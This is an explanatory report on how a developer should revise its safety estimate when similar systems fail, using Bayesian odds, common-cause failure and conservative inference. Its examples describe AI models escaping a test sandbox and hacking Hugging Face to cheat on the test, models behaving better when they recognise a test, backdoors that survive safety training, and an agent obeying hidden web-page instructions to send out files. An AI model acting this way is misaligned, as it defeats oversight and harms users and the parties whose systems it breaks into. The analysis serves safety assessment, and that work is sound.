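# Updating confidence in a system's safety after similar systems fail

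## The question and the terms it needs

People who assess a system's safety usually have evidence about how the system itself has behaved and how similar systems have behaved. Assessment is hard when these two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose a developer has run its system thousands of times and seen nothing go wrong. Then another developer announces that a system with some of the same components, or the same training methods, has failed badly. The first developer's system and test results have not changed, but the developer should still revise its estimate of the risk, and it is difficult to say by how much.

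News of the other system's failure can matter even if this system's tests were clean, because tests can miss flaws. A flaw that causes trouble once in 100,000 uses will probably not show up in several thousand runs, and a flaw that needs conditions the tests never create will not show up at all. The other developer may also have had a clean record until its system failed. If so, at least one system with the flaw has already passed tests of roughly this kind, and a second pass is less reassuring than it looked.

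The opposite reply, that our system will fail because theirs did, doesn't follow, because the cause may be in a part that only the other developer used. Our clean runs are also evidence against it, because a flaw that often caused failures would have caused one by now. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the flaw would cause a failure and whether the tests could have caught it.

Formal work on the problem began in the 1990s, with software whose failure could kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they submitted their first paper on the subject in 1990, after seeing requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so establishing such a figure by running the software and waiting was impractical. Assessors also relied on other evidence, including the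 development team's skill and the good record of earlier products. A maker would argue that because its previous systems had worked and the new one was similar, the new one deserved some of the same trust.

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, turned that argument into a probability model. They call two products similar if an assessor who has seen neither in operation would not favour either as the more reliable, though the products can still turn out quite different. A set of products that are similar in this sense makes up a product family. Their numerical examples suggested that even perfect records from earlier family members should raise confidence in a new product only modestly, and they recommended suspicion towards anyone who used similarity to claim more. None of the examples included failures in the earlier products. The paper mentions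 that case at the end, as one that would be interesting to investigate.

AI developers now face that reverse case, in which the news about similar systems is bad. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its own test logs after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident, and found three incidents it had missed. The count later rose to four, all in test environments from one outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

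### Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

This report uses "probability" in two senses. The failure probability, written p, is the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen use or test run. It depends on the system and how people use it. The probability that a particular flaw is present describes how much the developer knows, since the flaw is either there or it isn't. News about another company's product cannot change p, but it can change the probability that the flaw is present, and with it the developer's best estimate of p.

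The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning, which has a probability of 7/12 of winning and 5/12 of losing. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability. When a probability is small, the odds are nearly equal to it. For example, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101.

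The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio. For a flaw, this is

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the flaw is present) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the flaw is absent).

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however much of it there is, because it was equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

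The encyclopedia entry works through an example with American mortality figures for 2000. Of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of that year, about 2.4 million died during it. The odds that J. Doe, an American picked at random, died that year are therefore 2.4 to 272.6, or about 1 to 114. Now suppose we learn that Doe was 75 or older. About 57% of the people who died were that old, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of roughly 0.08.

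Doe's age was strong evidence that Doe had died, but Doe very probably survived the year because death was so unlikely to begin with. Similarly, alarming news about a similar system can be strong evidence that a system is unsafe and still leave it probably safe. Whether a likelihood ratio of 10 is cause for worry depends on the prior odds it multiplies.

This form of the rule is useful when colleagues disagree. An engineer who trusts the system and one who distrusts it will start from different odds, and may never settle that difference. But they can still agree on how much more probable the new evidence would be with the flaw than without it, which leaves only one number, the starting odds, in dispute.

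If a flaw rarely causes failures, a clean test run has a likelihood ratio only a little below 1, because a system with the flaw also passes nearly every run. Thousands of these ratios multiplied together can still provide strong evidence if each run adds new information. The same condition applies whenever likelihood ratios are multiplied. Each ratio has to measure what its evidence adds to the evidence already in the calculation, and someone who counts the same information twice will end up far too confident.

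### Why systems fail together

Another company's failure can have a likelihood ratio other than 1, even though its system usually has no contact with the one being assessed, because the same cause can make both fail. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out this idea of a common cause in a book published in 1956. In his example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights. Neither infects the other, but they eat at the same restaurants, where the food is sometimes bad.

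The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives probabilities for the story. The food is bad with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is bad and 0.1 if it is fine, or 0.17 overall. If the two illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill with probability 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.029. The actual probability is 0.073, about two and a half times as high.

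If a theatre manager hears only that the leading lady is ill, the probability that the leading man is ill too rises from 0.17 to 0.43 (0.073 divided by 0.17). It rises because her illness is evidence of bad food, which could make both actors ill, even though her illness has no effect on him. The probability of bad food rises from 0.1 to 0.47. A developer who reads about a competitor's failure is in the same position as the manager.

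If the manager already knows whether the food was bad, the leading lady's illness adds no information about the leading man. Likewise, a developer who can look directly for the cause of another system's failure, and settle whether it is present, learns nothing more about that cause from the failure itself. Even when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was to blame is 0.877, so on about one such night in eight the food was fine and the two illnesses were a coincidence. Two failures therefore don't prove a common cause, and a single failure in another system is much weaker evidence of one.

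Engineers have worked with this idea for decades, particularly in nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". For two systems from different developers, it helps to distinguish shared elements from shared flaws. A shared element is anything the systems have in common that could carry a cause of failure, such as model weights (the numbers that an AI system learns in training), data, a training method, software, a safeguard, a supplier or a test environment. A shared flaw is a specific cause of failure that reaches both systems through such an element. Many shared elements carry no flaw, and two systems with most of their parts in common can still fail for unrelated reasons.

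Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, argue that software-based components can be particularly susceptible to failing together, and they use past accidents to show that the danger is real. Copying would have this effect because two copies of a program contain exactly the same mistakes, unlike two pumps from one factory, which differ slightly and wear at different rates.

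### Dependence between runs of one system

A separate kind of dependence can exist within a single developer's test results, and it causes different problems. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model it with two numbers, the system's failure probability and the probability that a failure on one run is followed by a failure on the next. The runs are independent when the two are equal. When the second is larger, both failures and successes come in clusters.

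Dependence between runs can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a system fails on one run in 10,000. If its runs are independent, it has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 100,000 of them without a failure, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence against so high a failure rate. At the other extreme, where a failure is always followed by another failure, the first run determines the outcome of all the rest. The system then has a 0.9999 probability of completing 100,000 runs without a failure, and the same probability of completing a million, so a clean record of either length provides only as much information as a single clean run.

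Ordinary circumstances can push towards that extreme, though nobody expects to meet it in its pure form. Salako and Zhao mention unrepresentatively easy tests and a faulty test oracle. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run counts as a success, so if it is faulty, the log may show a pass when the system has failed. A clean record therefore means a set of test runs or uses in which no failure was *noticed*.

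Dependence between runs makes a developer's clean record weaker evidence of safety, while dependence between systems makes other developers' records relevant to its own. Either can occur without the other, but one shared element can produce both. For example, if two developers buy their tests from the same supplier and those tests have a blind spot, each developer's runs will repeatedly miss the same flaw, and the two clean records will be much closer to a single record than they appear.

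### The running example

Suppose Developer B has put its system through 3,000 test runs and its staff noticed no failures. Developer A, whose system shares some of B's components and methods, now discloses a serious failure. B wants to know how probable it is that its own system has the same flaw, and how that should change its estimate of the risk. Four invented numbers describe B's position, each standing for something a real developer would have to estimate.

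- The prior flaw probability, π, is the probability that B's system has the flaw before B takes account of either A's failure or its own tests, and it is 0.01.
- The carry-over probability, s, is the probability that the cause of A's failure is also present in B's system, and B puts it at 0.3 on the strength of what the two systems have in common.
- The detection probability, d, is the chance that one run exposes the flaw, if the flaw is present and the tests are able to show it, and it is 0.001.
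- The blind-test probability, b, is the probability that B's tests could not show the flaw however often B repeated them, and it is 0.2.

The detection probability d concerns one particular flaw under test conditions, while the failure probability p covers failures from every cause. A system can have a low d and a high p if its users regularly do something that the testers rarely tried.

In this list, s accounts for the link between the systems, and b accounts for the link between B's own runs. The second link is deliberately simplified. Either the tests can show the flaw and each run is a fresh chance to catch it, or they cannot and all 3,000 runs miss it. If b were 1, the clean record would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the tests would provide no evidence about whether B has this flaw.

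## Working out what clean tests could have found

Before Developer B considers any particular flaw, it can ask what its 3,000 clean runs show about its system's overall failure probability, p. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, so at some value of p a clean record becomes implausible. Assessors often draw the line at 5%, which means solving

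(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 runs, it gives an upper limit of 0.001. A system that fails more often than once in 1,000 runs would have had less than a 5% chance of producing B's record, and in that sense we can be 95% confident that p is below 0.001. Lowering the limit tenfold would take ten times as many clean runs.

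Strictly, that 95% is based on how often a bad system would pass. To get a probability for p itself, B needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely B considers each possible value of p before testing. *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024), a review for reliability engineers, uses a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing about the system, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With this prior, the probability that p is below 0.001 after 3,000 clean runs is also 95%, so the two approaches agree in this case.

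### The chance of an equally long clean run

The uniform prior gives a less comfortable answer about the future. The probability of m further clean runs, after n clean ones, is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) over the prior, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. The averages are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so

probability of m more clean runs = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half however large n is. After 3,000 clean runs, B has an even chance of 3,000 more and about a 0.3% chance of getting through a million uses without a failure. These figures are consistent with the 95% limit, because a system with p at 0.001 would fail about three times in the next 3,000 uses.

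Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for software that runs continuously. After a period without failure, an assessor with no prior knowledge should give even odds that the software will run for at least that long again before failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first have to observe a billion such hours. A more favourable prior doesn't help much. An assessor who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody then had a way to validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

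Fixing faults as testing finds them has a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early on, so most of the faults left after long testing cause failures only rarely. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

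### When the system may have no fault at all

A uniform prior assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, which is too pessimistic for some software. If an assessor has good reason to assign probability P to a system having no fault of the relevant kind, then the probability that the system never fails in that way is at least P, however long it is used.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, an assessor could try to show that p is no more than 0.00001. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 clean runs. A 90% probability that the software is fault-free would provide at least the same assurance.

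The belief needs its own support, such as a very simple design, a formal proof, or a record of earlier products that turned out to be sound. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, accept it as a possibility for a simple nuclear protection system but reject it for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. A developer of a large AI model could hardly claim that its system has no faults. But it can claim that one specific flaw is absent, and B already does so with 99% confidence by setting the prior flaw probability, π, at 0.01.

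### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who has settled on P must still describe what p might be if the software has faults. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply a whole distribution for p. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn the true failure probability of a good one.

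In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 99% sure that p is below 0.0005, instead of a full prior. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method to examine an informal argument from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 for the reactor's protection software, and the regulators accepted a requirement of one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the one in 10,000 figure could safely treat the one in 1,000 figure as true.

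Before any testing, that argument gives a weak result. If the assessor is 99% sure that p is below 0.0005, the worst case puts 99% of the belief at exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105, which is 21 times the stated figure. A single clean run rules out the system that always fails. The worst case then moves the 1% to a lower value of p, at which the system could have passed the tests but could still fail later. The table shows the chance of failure on the next use that Bishop and colleagues calculated for an assessor with that 99% belief and different degrees of belief that the software is fault-free.

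| Clean runs | No stated belief in fault-freeness | 50% belief | 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

Fifty clean runs remove most of the penalty, but without a belief in fault-freeness the figure can never drop below 0.0005, because the worst case puts the 99% at that value. With a 90% belief in fault-freeness, the figure falls about sixteenfold after 1,000 runs.

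Strigini and Povyakalo used the method to estimate the chance of surviving a further period as long as the one already observed. The assessor states only P. In the worst case, the remaining probability all falls on a single value of p, because a system that failed often would have failed already and one that failed very rarely would get through the next period too. For B's 3,000 runs and a P of 0.5, that value is about one failure in 3,400 runs. The chance of another clean period is then still above 80%, and with a P of 0.9 it is above 95%. The minimum chance is 2√P ÷ (1 + √P), so it depends heavily on P. If P is only 0.01, the worst-case chance is 18%, well below the one half that came from the uniform prior, so a uniform prior isn't a cautious way to express ignorance.

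In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much difference this makes. Earlier explicit solutions for the worst case mostly covered special cases. Theirs covers any number of statements about how likely p is to lie in particular ranges, and it works for records with or without failures. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs are enough to claim a 99% chance of 46 more. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p, and assumed the worst case consistent with them. To make the same claim, they needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

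So the uniform prior's exact shape, for which the assessor may have no evidence, reduced the required testing by a factor of eight to ten. The comparison is harsh because the three facts amount to almost no prior confidence in the software, and a developer with better evidence could need fewer runs. After one failure, the required total rises to 9,229 runs under the uniform prior and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative priors. With some choices of boundary, no amount of further testing can support the claim after a single failure.

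B can't use the same pessimistic prior for every question, because the worst case depends on the claim being assessed. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that one clean run nearly proves a system fault-free if we assume that a faulty system would fail almost every time, even though that assumption sounds pessimistic.

### Repeated scenarios and dependent runs

All these figures rest on assumptions that Bishop and colleagues state for the case of 4,602 runs. The tests must occur with the same probabilities as situations in real use, and the test oracle must never miss a failure. The arithmetic also treats the runs as independent. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a clean record is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

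Independence is doubtful whenever testers repeat scenarios. Suppose B's 3,000 runs consist of 60 scenarios with 50 repeats each. An AI model may answer differently each time, so the repeats add some information, but a model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. The within-scenario correlation measures how similar the outcomes are, from 0 for independent repeats to 1 for identical outcomes. Survey statisticians correct for it with the design effect, which for k repeats and correlation ρ is 1 + (k − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, and 3,000 runs give about as much information as 278 independent ones. By the rule of three, B's limit on p rises from 0.001 to about 0.011.

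The design effect describes the precision of an estimated failure rate, so 278 is only a rough guide for a record without failures, but it is still useful for planning. However many times B repeated the same 60 scenarios, the formula would give at most 300 independent runs, whereas 3,000 different scenarios run once each could be worth the full 3,000. B also cannot estimate ρ from its clean record, because the outcomes are all the same. It would have to use milder failures, or failures of an earlier version.

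Salako and Zhao's two-number model of clustered runs allows for this kind of dependence. They asked what happens when an assessor only suspects it. They imagined three assessors who start between 60% and 83% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Each allows a 5% chance that the outcomes cluster and a 5% chance that they alternate more than independent outcomes would. At first, the assessors' worst-case confidence grows almost as fast as it would if they had assumed independence. Then it peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system still hasn't failed.

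Confidence falls because outcomes may cluster. A system with any non-zero p and independent runs must fail eventually, so a long enough clean record is evidence against every such system, including the good ones, but not against a system that misses the target and whose runs all come out the same way. In the worst case, the assessor ends up believing the system is of this last kind. Salako and Zhao found that the chance of alternating outcomes made no noticeable difference.

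Their 2023 paper shows that a belief in fault-freeness prevents the collapse, since a fault-free system can also pass any number of runs. Confidence then rises to a ceiling and stays there. By their formula, if an assessor gives 70% to fault-freeness and 5% to clustering, confidence would level off at about 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.05), or 93%. Further clean runs could not distinguish fault-freeness from clustering, but a few failures sometimes can. In their self-driving example, isolated failures followed by long stretches of success allow confidence to approach certainty, because they are evidence against clustering.

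### Tests that differ from use

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that no method existed for predicting software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

A small mismatch between tests and real use can greatly raise the chance of a clean record. Suppose a system fails on one in ten requests of a certain awkward kind, and these make up 1% of real use. Its p is then 0.001. If B's tests matched real use, the system would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. But if the awkward requests make up only one in 10,000 of the tests, B's test set will contain 0.3 of them on average, and the system has a 97% chance of a clean record.

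Testers can also deliberately fill the tests with awkward requests. This makes the flaw much easier to find, so a clean result is strong evidence that the flaw is absent. But the result no longer gives a direct estimate of p, because the tests contain far more difficult cases than users would produce. A developer that wants both kinds of evidence should keep the two sets of runs separate.

### Tests that cannot show the flaw

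A model that misuses live internet access will look harmless in a sealed test environment, however long the test runs, because the trigger never arises. In other cases the failure happens and nobody notices. The incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed its old logs had been part of a record that looked clean. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought doubts about whether tests can reveal failures had become more important as computers improved. Cheap computing makes very long tests feasible, so the main uncertainty shifts from the number of runs to whether the test equipment and the oracle work.

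Tests of AI models can also miss flaws because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. It hides a flaw only if the model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, since a model may recognise a test and still fail it.

How much this weakens a clean record depends on whether recognition varies from run to run. Suppose the flaw appears only when the model mistakes the test for real use, and this happens independently in one run out of ten. The detection probability, d, falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the chance that 3,000 runs all miss the flaw rises from 5% to 74%. B could make up for this with 30,000 runs. But if every test contains the same giveaway, such as an obviously fictional company, and the model notices it each time, 30,000 runs would be no better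 than 3,000. A score for how accurately a model distinguishes tests from real use cannot show which case applies to B. B would learn more by running matched tasks with and without the giveaway and comparing how the model behaves.

Log review works the same way. If B's staff read a random tenth of the logs, they will miss nine failures in ten, but more runs will compensate. More runs will not help if the staff read every log but would not recognise this kind of failure.

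### More runs or different tests

In the running example, the detection probability, d, accounts for failures that one run might miss and another catch, and the blind-test probability, b, accounts for failures that every run would miss. B's value of 0.2 for b is the probability it gives that its tests as a whole are blind, not the share of runs that are blind. This could combine several smaller probabilities. For example, if B gives a 10% chance that its tests lack the trigger, 5% that its staff would overlook the failure, and 6% that the model always recognises the tests and behaves safely during them, and if these possibilities are independent, b is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.2.

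If the flaw is present, the probability that n runs all miss it is

b + (1 − b) × (1 − d)^n.

For B this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24. This is also the likelihood ratio, so the clean record multiplies B's odds of having the flaw by 0.24. The next table shows how this ratio changes with more testing.

| d | b | 3,000 clean runs | 30,000 clean runs | 300,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
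| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If d is ten times lower, it takes ten times as many runs to get back to the original figure. More runs can never bring the result below b. B has already tested enough to come close to that limit, so another 297,000 runs of the same kind would lower its figure only from 0.24 to 0.20. Cutting b to 0.02 would lower the figure to 0.07 with no extra runs. To cut b, B would have to change the tests or find out whether they work, for instance by planting known flaws and seeing how many its staff catch.

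## Reading another developer's failure report

B's clean record multiplies its odds of having the flaw by 0.24, but A's failure also affects those odds, by an amount that depends on the carry-over probability, s. B's developer put s at 0.3. A developer can estimate s by writing the other system's failure as a chain of events, marking which links its own system shares, and basing the estimate on the links that were necessary for the failure.

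### From a chain of events to a number

Most failures fit a chain of four links: a trigger, the system's behaviour, a missing safeguard and the harm. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes an example from July 2026, based on OpenAI's preliminary report. The trigger was an internal test of the models' hacking ability. The models looked for a way out of the test environment and found an unknown vulnerability in a package proxy, a server that passes software packages into a closed network. The missing safeguard was the isolation that should have kept them off the internet. The harm was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A headline about AI models hacking a company covers only the behaviour and the harm, but another developer's risk depends just as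 much on the trigger and the safeguard.

Now suppose Developer A's product is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. While working for a customer, the agent opened a web page containing hidden instructions to send files to an outside address, and it followed them. A's filter for outgoing messages checked the text but not the attachments, so the customer's confidential files went out. A explains each step of the failure in its report, and B compares each step with its own system.

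- **Trigger:** shared. B's agent also reads web pages that strangers have written.
- **Behaviour:** partly shared. Both models started from the same base weights, but B trained its model further. B puts the probability that its model would also obey such instructions at 0.8.
- **Missing safeguard:** partly shared. B buys its filter from the same supplier but runs a newer version. It puts the probability that this version also ignores attachments at 0.75.
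- **Harm:** shared. B's agent handles confidential files too.

The failure needed all four links, so B multiplies their probabilities:

s = 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.6.

Each number should be the probability of that link given that the earlier links are present. This makes no difference if the model and the filter are unrelated. But if one supplier had provided both, a fault in the model would make a fault in the filter more likely, and an estimate of 0.75 made without accounting for this would be too low. A link that is not shared should rarely get a zero, because B's engineers could have made the same mistake on their own.

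B must also leave its 3,000 clean runs out of this estimate. If it lowered the 0.8 because its tests had gone well, and later multiplied its odds by 0.24 for the same tests, it would count them twice. It can use facts about how it built the system, such as the filter's version number.

### What two systems can share

The table lists the elements that two AI systems are most likely to have in common.

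| Shared element | Failure it can carry | How a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A bad habit or hidden backdoor that later training leaves in place | Compare the exact model versions, then try the reported trigger on the base model and on one's own |
| Training data | False or malicious documents that teach both models the same behaviour | Search one's own data for the documents or sources that the other developer names |
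| Training method | A reward for answers that look right to the people or models grading them | Compare the grading procedures, and try tasks on which a wrong answer looks convincing |
| Agent software | A bug that gives the model too much access or presents web text as the user's orders | Compare versions and software libraries, and try to reproduce the bug without the model |
| Safeguards | The same gap in a filter, monitor or access control | Send known bad cases through one's own copy |
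| Evaluation supplier | Wrong settings in the test environment, or a type of failure that the tests never reveal | Inspect the environment's actual settings, and plant a known flaw to see whether the tests catch it |

Later training doesn't necessarily remove a problem in the base weights. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove it. So B can't assume that its own further training fixed the problem in the weights it shares with A.

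Training methods are harder to compare, because different methods can have the same weakness. Dung and Mai examined seven methods for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which such methods might fail. They distinguish general failure modes, which affect many methods, from specific ones, which affect a narrow family. For example, one method trains models by having them debate in front of a human judge, and it works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. A developer that never used debate has little reason to worry if that condition doesn't hold. A sudden jump in what AI systems can do, however, might make several methods fail at once. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods share many failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, so B can use it to decide which causes to consider but not to set a value for s. Researchers' measurements of how often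 different models make the same mistakes are a better starting point for that.

If B and A share an evaluation supplier whose tests missed A's flaw, B should reconsider its blind-test probability, b, as well as s.

Some of the checks in the table are also tests. If B tries A's trigger on its own agent and nothing happens, B can use the result to lower s or count it as a new clean test, but not both.

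### When the report leaves out the cause

Many failure reports are much less informative than A's. *Learning From Organizational Incidents* (Huber, van Wijgerden and colleagues, 2009) describes a safety audit at a European chemical company with more than a dozen plants on one site, which included interviews with 28 operators and 21 managers. Staff could learn of an accident in another plant from the company's internal website, but they couldn't find out what had caused it or what management had done to prevent another. Many wanted to know more. A competitor has more reasons than a plant in the same company to keep the cause of an accident to itself.

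Suppose that A had disclosed only that its agent sent a customer's files to an outsider after reading a web page. B would then have to list the possible causes, give each a weight for how likely it is to be the true one, and estimate the carry-over probability for each separately. The overall s is the weighted average:

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …, where the weights add up to 1.

| Possible cause of A's failure | Weight | Probability that B has it | Weight × probability |
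|---|---|---|---|
| The base model tends to obey instructions in web pages | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| A's agent software presents web text as the user's orders | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Something B has not thought of | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 |

This is where the 0.3 in the running example comes from. The 0.6 is from the earlier calculation and already accounts for the filter. B wrote its own agent software, so it puts the probability that it made A's mistake there at only 0.05. The last row is a guess, but leaving it out would imply that the list is complete.

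A small extra detail can change the weights. Suppose A adds that the failure happened again after it replaced its agent software. B thinks this would be a tenth as likely if the old software had been to blame as under the other two explanations. B therefore multiplies the second weight by 0.1 and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives about 0.63, 0.06 and 0.31. The carry-over probability rises from 0.30 to 0.44.

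If A named the cause, s would be 0.6 for the base model or 0.05 for the software, a twelvefold difference. B should therefore ask A or their shared suppliers about the cause before putting much effort into refining the 0.3. Until it gets an answer, B should keep the rows separate if its tests expose some causes better than others, because a clean record would then count against some rows more than others.

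### Differences that had no part in the failure

A developer reading about a competitor's failure may be tempted to look for reasons why it couldn't happen to their own system. *Distancing Through Differencing* (Cook and Woods, 2006) named this habit. Reviewers concentrate on differences, real or imagined, between the place, people and circumstances of an incident and their own, and so conclude that they have nothing to learn from it. Cook and Woods studied a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance on a machine in a large high-technology factory. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out by cutting off the flow of chemicals. The organisation was a good one by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of what the fire meant. A single case can't show how common the habit is, but this one does show that competent organisations can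 have it.

B will always be able to find differences between itself and A. A's customers might be law firms while B's are hospitals, A might have a smaller safety team, and its model might be a year older. To decide whether a difference matters, B can ask whether A's failure would have happened without it. If A had served hospitals, its agent would still have read the web page and sent the files, so the difference in customers shouldn't lower s. The failure would not have happened if A's agent had been unable to open web pages, so a developer whose agent can't open them has a good reason to lower s. That developer should still check whether hidden instructions could arrive by another route, such as email. When B has a protection that A lacked, it should ask whether that protection would have stopped A's failure. A larger safety team is a reason to lower s only if B can say what the team would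 have done differently.

The test can mislead when a failure had more than one sufficient cause. Suppose A's filter ignored attachments and an engineer had also switched the filter off that day. Fixing either problem alone would not have saved the files, so neither seems to matter. B should ask what would have happened if A had fixed both. It would then see that it needs a filter that checks attachments and is switched on.

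The opposite mistake is to count one system's failure against another because the two look alike. A and B both sell agents that run on large language models, but so do many other companies. If that similarity were enough, A's failure would count equally against all of them. The question is again whether the failure would have happened without the feature the systems share.

Failures that look alike in the headlines can have different causes. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models to one testing company's misconfigured environment. Diario TI's account of OpenAI's incident doesn't fit that description, because it involves an internal test and a vulnerable proxy. The behaviour and the harm were much alike, but a customer of the testing company would need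 to check the company's test environment, while a developer that relies on a similar proxy would need to check the proxy.

### Counting causes instead of reports

Developers publish some of their failures, but they have little reason to announce that they searched their records and found nothing. The number of published failures is therefore weak evidence of how common a flaw is. Five reports would be much more alarming if five developers had looked for the flaw than if 500 had.

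Suppose that after A's disclosure, 40 developers carry out a look-back review, a search of their own past logs for the kind of failure that A reported. Four of them find one and publish it. The other 36 find nothing, and three of those publish that result. Four of the seven published reviews, or 57%, then report a failure, though only 10% of all the reviews found one. Published reviews can also understate the rate, if developers that find failures don't publish them. To estimate a rate, B needs to know how many developers looked, how thoroughly they looked, and whether they would have published either result.

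Reports also overlap. Suppose three developers report that confidential files got past the same supplier's filter, and B wants to know whether the filter is faulty. If B gives each report a likelihood ratio of 10 and treats the three as independent, it will multiply its odds by 1,000, which raises a prior probability of 0.01 to 0.91. But if all three failures come from one fault that the supplier has already confirmed, they amount to one piece of evidence about that fault, and a single factor of 10 raises the probability to only 0.09. The second and third reports still show that the fault can cause trouble in different products, which may be a reason to raise s. If the three reports had separate causes, B would have to work out a carry-over probability for each.

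Silence from other developers is weak evidence that a system is sound unless they looked for the flaw and would have reported it. Suppose Developer C uses the same filter as B and has reported no failure. B thinks there is a 0.5 chance that C looked, a 0.8 chance that C would find the fault if it looked and the fault was there, and a 0.5 chance that C would then tell anyone. If the filter is faulty, C would report a failure with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 and stay silent with probability 0.8. If the filter is sound, C would have no failure to report, so the probability of silence is 1. C's silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which is barely informative. If C credibly announced that it had searched and found nothing, the ratio would be 0.2, the chance that C missed a fault that was there.

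An organisation can also record few incidents because its staff have come to see them as normal. The records of the chemical company that Huber and colleagues audited showed almost no incidents in a recent period. But almost everyone there said that small incidents happened all the time. These usually went unreported, and most operators regarded even acid in the eyes or a skin burn as minor.

### What developers must report

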